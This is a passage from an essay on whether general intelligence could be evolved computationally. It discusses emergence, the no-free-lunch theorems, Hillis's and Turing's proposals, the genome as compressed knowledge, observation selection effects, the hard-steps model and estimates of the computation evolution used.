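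The usual definition also excludes almost nothing. If emergence means that high-level behaviour comes from many interacting low-level elements, then everything bigger than a quark is emergent. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes.

This complaint is a bigger problem for engineers than for philosophers. Someone who wants to evolve an intelligence has to decide what the parts are, how they interact, how many there should be and what selection will reward. Saying that intelligence will emerge doesn't help with any of these decisions.

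*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon conveys more than calling it a phenomenon, because it means that the whole has properties its parts lack. This is correct, but nearly everything is emergent in that sense.

Bedau's weak emergence is a stronger reply because it excludes outcomes that can be predicted without running the simulation. In the Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called a glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone can divide by four to work out that it will be a million cells away after four million steps, so its position is not weakly emergent. The final state of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, although a mathematician could refute this by finding a way to predict it without simulating each step. One could test an evolutionary program similarly, by giving a team its full code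 and asking them to forecast the outcome without running it.

So "emergence" can be a meaningful term, but weak emergence gives no reason to expect that intelligence will evolve. It supports only the claim that an evolved intelligence would be unforeseen. Turing's number program may well be weakly emergent too, and it is useless. And if simulation is the only way to find out what a system will do, nobody can tell beforehand whether a proposed experiment will produce intelligence or noise.

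Holland's building-block hypothesis came closer to what Yudkowsky asks for. Experimenters could vary parts of it, such as the length of the blocks and the rewards for combining them, so the Royal Road experiments could show that one of its predictions was wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The most precise argument for design is mathematical. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. On this average, a method that moves towards higher scores does no better than one that moves towards lower scores.

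The theorem covers searches through a finite set of candidates with a finite set of possible scores. A search chooses each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tested and their scores, and repeated tests of the same candidate do not count. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the result like this:

$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,a))\big) \;=\; \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

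Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions that give each candidate a score, and each $f$ is one fitness landscape. The letters $a$ and $b$ are any two search methods, and $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of scores that method $a$ obtains from its first $m$ tests on landscape $f$. The function $c$ turns that list into a measure of performance, such as the best score so far. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 when its arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the landscapes on which a method achieves performance $k$, and the counts are equal for every $k$.

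A search space of three candidates, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. If each candidate scores 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible landscapes. A fixed search always tests A, then B, then C. A responsive search tests B first, then A if B scored 1 or C if B scored 0, and finally the remaining candidate.

| Landscape (scores of A, B, C) | Scores in the order the fixed search finds them | Scores in the order the responsive search finds them |
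|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The second and third columns contain the same eight sequences in a different order. Each search finds a 1 at its first test on four landscapes, at its second on two and at its third on one. The responsive search needs one fewer test than the other search on three landscapes, but two more on one landscape and one more on another, so the totals match.

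This is because the scores already found give no information about the rest. Of the four landscapes on which B scores 1, A scores 1 on two and 0 on two. The same even split holds for every untested candidate at every stage, so a clever rule for choosing the next test has no information to use.

### What the sceptics conclude

In larger search spaces, the theorem shows how much a successful search depends on its landscape. On the 64-bit landscape of eight separate blocks, Mitchell's genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 tests. Now suppose the same scores are reassigned to the strings at random. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, the average number of tests over all such shufflings is the number of candidates plus one, divided by the number of best candidates plus one. With 2^64 strings and a single best one, every method needs about 9 × 10^18 tests on average, or 150 trillion times as many as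 the genetic algorithm needed before the shuffle. The algorithm and the scores are the same in both cases, but on the original landscape, similar strings tend to have similar scores.

Wolpert and Macready express this as a product of two lists, each with one entry per landscape. The first list depends only on the search method, and the second gives the probability of meeting each landscape. A method performs well when it suits the landscapes that are likely to occur. In the three-candidate example, if all eight landscapes are equally likely, both searches have a 1/2 chance of finding a 1 at the first test. If only the landscapes 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1 ever occur, the chance is 1 for the fixed search and 0 for the responsive one.

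Sceptics conclude that a designer has to choose an encoding in which similar strings behave similarly and a fitness function that rises gradually towards the goal, and that the program then uses the designer's knowledge. William Dembski, who defends intelligent design in biology, took the argument furthest. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Coevolution and Dynamic Fitness Functions* (2004), he claimed that genetic algorithms cannot model undirected evolution because a programmer must fine-tune the fitness function. In *Fitness among competitive agents*, Dembski grants that evolutionary computation does better than blind search and asks where its power comes from.

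An evolutionary search for general intelligence would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Its designers would need an encoding of minds in which small changes often make small improvements, and nobody knows how to write one. Adding processors would not solve this, because on a fitness landscape with no usable structure they only make a blind search faster.

### How far the theorems reach

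The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint show that when every landscape in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it also contains every reshuffling of each member's scores. For example, suppose one of three candidates, A, B and C, scores 1 and the other two score 0. The three possible landscapes form such a set, and every search needs two tests on average to find the 1. If the landscape where C scores 1 is removed, a search that tests A and then B needs 1.5 tests on average, while one that tests C, then A, then B needs 2.5.

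Realistic problems easily break the condition. They do so if scores never jump by the largest possible amount between neighbours, or if the landscape has fewer local optima than it could have. Igel and Toussaint modestly describe the result as the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

Some search methods can do better than others when problems are unevenly distributed. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that pointing to an uneven distribution does not tell anyone which method to use. Averaged over all possible distributions, the methods again perform equally well. A defender of evolutionary search therefore has to argue that the problems of interest suit mutation and selection in particular.

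Life on Earth is decent evidence that some landscapes suit evolution without a programmer arranging them, since small inherited variations eventually produced brains. The no free lunch theorems require a match between search and problem, but physics and the environment can supply that match as easily as a designer can. Wolpert himself reviewed Dembski's use of the theorems and called it "written in jello". The search may also need little knowledge of the problem. Random-mutation hill climbing solved Mitchell's block landscape with only a rule for accepting or rejecting single flips.

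The sceptics' point is harder to dismiss for an artificial world, because its designers write the physics as well as the encoding. They have to include whatever features made Earth's fitness landscapes searchable, and nobody has a list of those features.

The theorem doesn't favor design over evolution, though, because it applies to human engineers too. They also search among possible designs and learn from the results, so they have no advantage either when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert applies the same reasoning to science. Suppose one scientist chooses between prediction methods by cross-validation, which means testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Another scientist keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well on new cases. People still test theories because they assume, without being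 able to prove it, that the first scientist's approach works better in the actual world.

The same reasoning limits how general "general intelligence" can be. No system, evolved or designed, can beat guessing when its performance is averaged over all problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids this result by giving simple environments more weight. Wolpert criticizes attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorems with similar tools, because they assume a particular distribution of problems and then show that some methods do better under it. That assumption may well suit the actual world. An evolved problem solver would depend on some such assumption, as people do.

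### The exception for competing players

Wolpert and Macready, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, found an exception to them in 2005. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* shows that some methods are better on average over all possible problems in self-play, where players compete in training to produce a champion that later meets an outside opponent. The champion is judged by its worst possible result against any opponent's reply.

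In their smallest example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays the player either 1/2 or 1. That makes 16 possible games. Suppose that in training, against the second reply, move 1 paid 1/2 and move 2 paid 1. Four of the 16 games fit these results. In all four, move 1 has a worst case of 1/2. Move 2 has a worst case of 1/2 in two of them and 1 in the other two, for an average of 3/4. A champion that picks move 2 therefore does better by 1/4 on average than one that picks move 1, although all 16 games were equally likely at the start. In this example, the lead stays the same when the opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs and has to guess the rest.

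This works because a move's worst case can be no better than any bad result already seen for it. Unlike in ordinary optimization, the training results therefore carry information about untried replies.

The exception is real, but it applies only where there is a champion and a final contest. Wolpert and Macready say that the original theorem still holds for typical biological coevolution, which has neither, so the exception does not explain how intelligence evolved on Earth. It is more useful to someone who trains game-playing programs against each other, though that person still has to supply the game.

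A more practical objection is that even if an evolutionary search could produce intelligence in principle, it might need more computing power than anyone could supply, or reach a dead end where no small change leads to anything better.

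## The position in between: emergence that is given knowledge

Hillis, the designer of the Connection Machine, did not believe intelligence would simply appear once a network was big enough. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) calls this idea seductive because it would let people build an intelligence without first understanding one. Like Yudkowsky nineteen years later, he complains that it gives builders no guidance. But he thought emergence could still produce part of an intelligence if people supplied the rest.

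His evidence that a little understanding can go a long way comes from fluids. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow for more than a century but can solve them only in a few simple cases. A parallel computer can simulate the flow much more crudely. Identical particles move at a single fixed speed along the lines of a hexagonal grid and bounce off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules do nothing of the kind, yet Hillis reports that the model produces smooth flow, streams of vortices and turbulence indistinguishable from the real thing. He credits this to two features it shares with real fluids, the conservation of energy and of the number of particles. (In this model the two are really one law, since every particle has the same energy. The other law that matters is conservation of momentum, which comes with the billiard-ball collisions.)

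The physicists who built this model already knew a lot about fluids, and Hillis says this helped them decide which features to keep. For example, the flow in an earlier model on a square grid depended on the direction of the grid lines, so later models used hexagons. Nobody knows nearly as much about which features of a brain matter for thinking. Hillis had also evolved number-sorting programs without understanding how they worked, but he admits that he would have had little idea what to fix if the simulation had failed.

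### The apes and the songs

Hillis uses a parable, which he calls a story and not a theory, to explain which part of intelligence he expected to emerge. About two and a half million years ago, some apes liked to imitate sounds. The catchier sequences of sounds, or "songs", spread, combined and competed for the limited number of apes to sing them. At first the songs were parasites. Then some came to fit particular moods or activities, and an ape that listened could tell that another had found food or was about to attack. From then on, apes benefited from remembering and understanding songs, and their brains grew. In this story, human intelligence is a partnership between the brains that developed from those of the apes and the knowledge and ways of thinking that developed from the songs.

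This is the kind of merger Agüera y Arcas has in mind. Hillis compares it to Freeman Dyson's theory of the origin of life, in which parasitic DNA infected drops of oil that already had a metabolism. An artificial emergent system would take the place of the ape. Hillis guesses that it would not be intelligent itself and would need to be "inoculated with human knowledge", much as we teach a child. It would pick up bad ideas as well as good ones.

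He also has a practical reason for this shortcut. Intelligence would probably never have evolved in creatures without elaborate senses and limbs, but a mind that already exists may need far less. For example, people may owe their intelligence partly to the opposable thumb, but someone without thumbs can still think. A machine that is given knowledge may therefore not need the whole world in which that knowledge evolved.

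The drawback of giving the system knowledge is that the outcome is less alien. Hillis expected to get a human intelligence living in an artificial mind. Its builders might not understand how it worked, but it would think largely with ideas people had given it, so it would be at best a partial example of an unforeseen form of intelligence.

### Hillis's estimates of size and speed

Hillis also estimated how much information such a mind would have to store. If synapses hold memories, the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses give an upper limit, though much of that capacity may be idle. The game of twenty questions gives a lower limit. Skilled players need nearly all their questions, so two players must have about 2^20, or a million, possible objects in common.

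Hillis bases his main estimate on the speed of memorising. In experiments with random syllables, people store at most about one "chunk" per second, and he takes a chunk to contain less than 100 bits. Twenty years of sixteen-hour days contain about 420 million seconds, so someone who learned at top speed throughout and never forgot anything would know less than 50 billion bits by age twenty.

Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone stores more than a few bits per second of anything, though the eyes take in more than a million times as much. He cites tests of people who have exceptionally exact visual memories. They get about five minutes to memorise a square of 100 by 100 random dots, and he thinks that storing a few hundred bits is probably enough to pass, which is only about one bit per second. A few bits per second over 420 million seconds comes to roughly 10^9 bits, which Hillis took as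 his estimate, give or take two orders of magnitude. He found it distressing that his lifetime of memories might fit on a reel of magnetic tape.

To estimate speed, Hillis assumed that a practical encoding would take up ten times the minimum space, or 10^10 bits, and that a mind must go through large parts of its knowledge several times a second. Ten complete passes per second make 10^11 bits per second. Conventional computers managed 10^6 to 10^8, but a Connection Machine with 65,536 processors could already reach that rate. This estimate is less reliable than the first. Hillis admits that the match with his own machine is "not entirely coincidence", and that most of the experimental evidence favoured a brain that reasons and retrieves memories one step at a time.

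Present machines far exceed both of Hillis's figures. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. At eight bits each, they occupy 8 × 10^12 bits, which is 8,000 times his central estimate and 80 times the top of his range. A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can read its memory about 270 times as fast as he thought necessary. The storage comparison is a bit unfair because Hillis was estimating one person's knowledge in its most compact form, while a language model draws on the writing of millions of people. But an ordinary desktop computer did not think even though it had passed both of his figures by about 2010.

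The estimates cover the memory and speed that a mind needs to use its knowledge, but leave out the work of acquiring it through learning. In Thiel's *Danny Hillis interview* (2016), Hillis says that even the Connection Machine lacked the power to train neural networks properly, though it could crudely recognise a hammer or a pair of pliers. The methods worked once people had far more data and machines thousands of times faster. In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, recorded the same year, he says that he had increased the number of simulated neurons perhaps 10,000 times and was still short by a factor of a thousand or a million. He adds that this kind of recognition is only a part of intelligence.

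### Turing's child machine

Turing had arrived at the same figure in 1950. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, but Turing said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play his imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write 10^9 digits in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and he wanted a faster method.

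Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and so would be easy to program. He didn't expect anyone to get it right the first time, so an experimenter would have to build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it and doesn't have to wait for a random one.

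People's knowledge enters this search twice, first in choosing the changes and then in teaching the result. Turing also saw that the teaching can't consist only of rewards and punishments, because each conveys at most one bit of information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through yes-or-no guesses, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to also give the machine facts and orders in some language. A fitness function has a similar limitation, because a score shows how well a candidate did but not why.

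Turing built one machine that learned from reward and punishment. He taught it a few things, but his teaching method was so unorthodox that he did not consider the experiment a success.

### The genome as compressed knowledge

Biology suggests that brains are less blank at birth than Turing hoped. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse reared by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

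The genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain, though, and Zador shows this with a short calculation. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits. The list is therefore some 600,000 times too long, or about six orders of magnitude. (The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome can specify every one.)

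The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and these can be short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a simple grid of any size. The animal then learns the rest. When young rats first explore outside the nest, their brains form a map of the surroundings, so the ability to make maps is innate, but they have to learn the map of each new place. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop around each animal's own learning, the same structure as Clune's meta-learning.

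The physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum reached a similar view earlier. *What is Thought?* (Baum, 2004) argues that evolution did most of the computing needed to produce a mind and stored the result in DNA as a compact program. In a talk on the book, Baum called the genome the source code and the brain its executable. In Baum's account, children learn words quickly because a word is only a label for something the mind can already compute. Baum also agrees with Hillis about the songs, since he attributes most of the difference between human and ape thinking to what people have passed on through language.

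Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long and that evolution tried roughly 10^35 creatures on the way to people. Turing's sixty programmers could type 80 million bits in under four years, so the difficulty lies in finding the right ones. With 10^35 trials, an exhaustive search could only cover programs up to a little over 100 bits long. But if the number of trials needed grew only as the fourth power of the length, which is Baum's illustration and not a measured rate, 80 million bits would take about 10^32 trials, fewer than evolution had. Palermo also points out that evolution has no fixed target and no clear standard for the best organism. Ants, for example, vastly outnumber people.

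Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, uses limbs to explain how evolution could search so efficiently. In an animal, muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. One mutation that lengthens a bone can therefore produce a complete, working, longer limb. If an engineer specified the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, every change to the bones would need matching changes to the other three. Compact rules like the animal's make a fair share of random mutations meaningful. They provide the match between encoding and problem that efficient search needs under the no-free-lunch theorems.

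Zador adds that a small genome may be an advantage, because it favours general rules over special cases. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes artificial versions in which a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones on two small tasks, and that their weights were far more compressible. This supports the claim that a compact code can specify a working network, but results on two small tasks don't show that it can specify a generally intelligent one.

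Compression also doesn't amount to understanding. In *What Is Thought?*, a review of Baum's book, Laakso observes that nobody thinks the file compressor WinZip understands the files it shrinks, and asks why a better compressor would. Baum has a partial answer, because he requires a program to act effectively in the world as well as be compact, and WinZip doesn't do that. But then much of the explanation for understanding has to come from the world in which the program acts, rather than from its compactness.

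### Objections from both sides

Someone who favours design can accept nearly all of this and still see no need for evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, and an animal's lifetime of learning to the training itself. In that picture engineers take the place of evolution, as Turing's experimenter already partly did.

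Whether engineers can do that job depends on how much the genome supplies. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a rival view in which a general learning mechanism builds most of the mind's special abilities during life. If that is right, the starting point could be simple enough to write by hand, as Turing hoped. Baum thought writing it by hand was hopeless, because the mind seems to contain a great many ingenious modules and each would take at least a doctoral thesis to work out. Language models give the rival view some support, since they become fluent after starting from random weights within a fairly simple designed structure. But they need far more words than any child hears, which is what Zador would expect of a learner without a good innate starting point.

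Zador's own argument for copying the brain looks weaker now. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a set of specifically human abilities, so only a machine built like a brain could match it. He answers the objection that aeroplanes fly without resembling birds by pointing out that an aeroplane cannot dive for fish. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks fell short of a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but networks with little resemblance to a brain have since become very good at both.

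The objection from the evolutionary side is that people are poor judges of what knowledge to supply. Clune asks how many essential building blocks of intelligence remain undiscovered, and warns that combining them would be extraordinarily hard even if people had them all, because a module that works well with some parts may fail with others. Baum had by then raised his estimate of how many creatures evolution tested to 10^44, and he considered simulating evolution as hopeless as programming by hand. He proposed that people divide a problem into meaningful concepts and give examples of each, while an evolutionary search finds the code. This would make the search much smaller, but it would depend on people choosing the right concepts, so Clune's objection counts against it.

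This is less of a problem for Hillis's plan, because he would pass on human knowledge wholesale, including bad ideas, without first sorting it into parts. A committed evolutionist could still point out that the songs in his parable evolved among the apes without anyone supplying them, and that a simulation given human songs might never develop its own.

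## Whether evolution's success on Earth could be repeated in a computer

Baum thought that simulating evolution was hopeless, whereas Moravec and Chalmers took evolution's success on Earth as a reason for optimism. The disagreement is about how lucky that success was and how much computation a simulation would need. If intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, a single good simulation might produce it, but if it evolves on only one in a billion, an experimenter might have to simulate a billion planets. Simulating even one may take too much computation.

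### The observation selection effect

Bats and dolphins use sonar, so sonar is probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve. If it were, people would most likely live on a planet without it. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that the same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because observers will find intelligence on their own planet however rarely it evolves. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

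Shulman and Bostrom consider two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet. But if intelligence is as rare as in the second case, a faithful simulation of the Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it.

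Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about such cases, and they give different answers. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who knows this setup finds that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of their kind. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent are. Being in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

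The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so it is then 100 times as likely before anyone looks at a room number. Seeing the room number makes heads more likely by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that people evolved is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every civilisation finds itself on a planet where it happened. Under the self-indication assumption, the same fact is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if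 the biological evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one.

That is a strong conclusion to reach without any evidence from biology. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who initially gives even a small probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain that they exist. Some philosophers accept these consequences. Anyone who rejects them must base the case that intelligence evolves easily on details of Earth's history that the selection effect does not guarantee.

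### Evidence from other clever animals

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors, not that complex learning and tool use would also evolve in crows. If these abilities had needed extraordinary luck, observers should usually find them only in their own line of descent.

On Earth, signs of intelligence appear in several separate lines of animals. Moravec's examples include octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, can recognise themselves in mirrors.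 Shulman and Bostrom consider these cases good evidence that evolution didn't need great luck to get from a worm's nerves to a crow's brain.

The evidence leaves gaps at both ends of that stretch. Neurons, which all these animals inherited, could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The animals' common ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which those lineages inherited from a common ancestor. An obscure feature of early nerves could similarly have made large brains possible.

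No other living animal has human-level intelligence. Crow and octopus brains may work in ways that do not extend to it, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. Alternatively, human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from brains like these, but the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche of the dominant tool user, so the absence of other species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve.

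Engineers already have artificial neurons, so they do not need to wait for nerves to evolve. This helps only if artificial neurons capture whatever made biological neurons so useful.

### The hard-steps model

The date at which people appeared is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers with the time the Sun would keep Earth habitable. The first depends on biology and the second on the physics of stars, so Carter saw no reason to expect them to be close. If evolution usually needed much less time than it had, people should have appeared early in Earth's history. They appeared late, so Carter concluded that evolution usually needs much more time than that. Most Earth-like planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

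Carter supposed that the delay came from a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable life. If a planet must pass $n$ such steps in order, its chance of finishing by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. Among the planets that finish at all within a habitable period $T$, this is the share that has done so by time $t$:

$$\text{share finished by time } t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

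The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so $t/T$ is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 percent of successful planets would have completed it by now. With seven steps the figure is about 22 percent, close to the 21 percent that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With twenty it is 1.3 percent, and with a hundred it is about one in three billion. The Earth's timing is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but is strong evidence against hundreds.

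The timing of evolution's steps on Earth gives almost no information about how hard each step was. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and the public hears only about burglars who succeed. In those cases, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years, because the public would hear about it only if it happened to open quickly. So the timing can rule out a long series of unlikely steps, but not a single step with odds of 10^1000 to one against.

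The model is more informative about recent history. Hard steps should be scattered across the whole period, so two of them are unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven, and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, there is less than a 1 percent chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step separates humans from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

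The timing of evolutionary steps can also fail to reveal some kinds of luck. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most are of a type that can never evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever type comes first fills the available niches. Planets where a suitable type came first would then have the same timetable as the others.

### A late start without hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reason for our late arrival, which is that conditions on Earth did not allow it sooner. The paper examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and fairly evenly spaced, as the hard-steps model predicts. But the main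 reason for calling them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

An event can also look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, complex cells captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent internal parts. An amoeba called *Paulinella* independently did much the same thing about 100 million years ago, but biologists long believed that it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

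A first success can also prevent a second. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability. Their oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Low oxygen could also explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's history. People need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the Earth reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of its history had passed. If no animal like us could have lived earlier, our late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is improbable.

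Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They grant that if the rise of oxygen was lucky, the hard steps would be geological rather than biological. Their account removes one argument that intelligence is hard to evolve, but does not show that it is easy. The convergent evolution of clever animals is still better evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

If a lack of oxygen held evolution back on Earth, a simulation might avoid much of the four-billion-year wait, because a programmer can set the oxygen level at the start or leave oxygen out. But if evolution depended on the world changing in the right ways, the simulation's designers would have to know which changes mattered.

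Intelligence could also be relatively hard for evolution to produce but relatively easy for people, as Shulman says of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But this gives little reason to expect a genetic algorithm to produce intelligence, because the algorithm searches much as evolution does.

### How much computing evolution used

Suppose the Earth was not especially lucky and one simulated history would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would need to be to simulate that history in a year. They count only nervous systems, since an engineer with electricity doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They count neurons rather than animals because testing a candidate usually takes far more computation than creating one, and here testing means letting a brain develop, learn and act.

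Insects supply most of the neurons. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time, and if each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add very little. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

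Running a billion years in one year means running at a billion times natural speed. The required speed in FLOPS is therefore 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the cost of simulating one neuron in real time, and that cost depends on how much detail matters:

| Type of neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
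| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom print a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a slip. The cheapest neuron they mention costs 1,000 FLOPS less three orders of magnitude, which is 1 FLOPS, and 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 is 10^34. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to perform one operation about every seventeen minutes. (Subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would produce the printed figure, though that is only a guess at what happened.)

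Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude, for a speed of about 10^31 FLOPS, which just about reaches the printed figure but is only a thousandth of the corrected one.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, later made a similar estimate to forecast when AI would transform the economy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calls it the evolution anchor and puts it at about 10^41 FLOP in total. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the calculation. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds. The typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose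 brain performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at once. Multiplying these three figures gives 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the corrected low end of the table, but the agreement is partly coincidence. A nematode such as *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra in effect counts about 3 × 10^23 neurons at some 30 FLOPS each, which is fewer neurons than in the table but more computation for each. For the human brain, Cotra uses 10^15 FLOPS, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, the 10^25 neurons in the table would perform about 3 × 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, tens of thousands of times the evolution anchor. The most detailed models in the table may be more detailed than necessary. In a report on the brain's computing power, Open Philanthropy gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching a human brain takes more than 10^21 FLOPS, or 10^10 per neuron.

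### Savings, and the cost of a world

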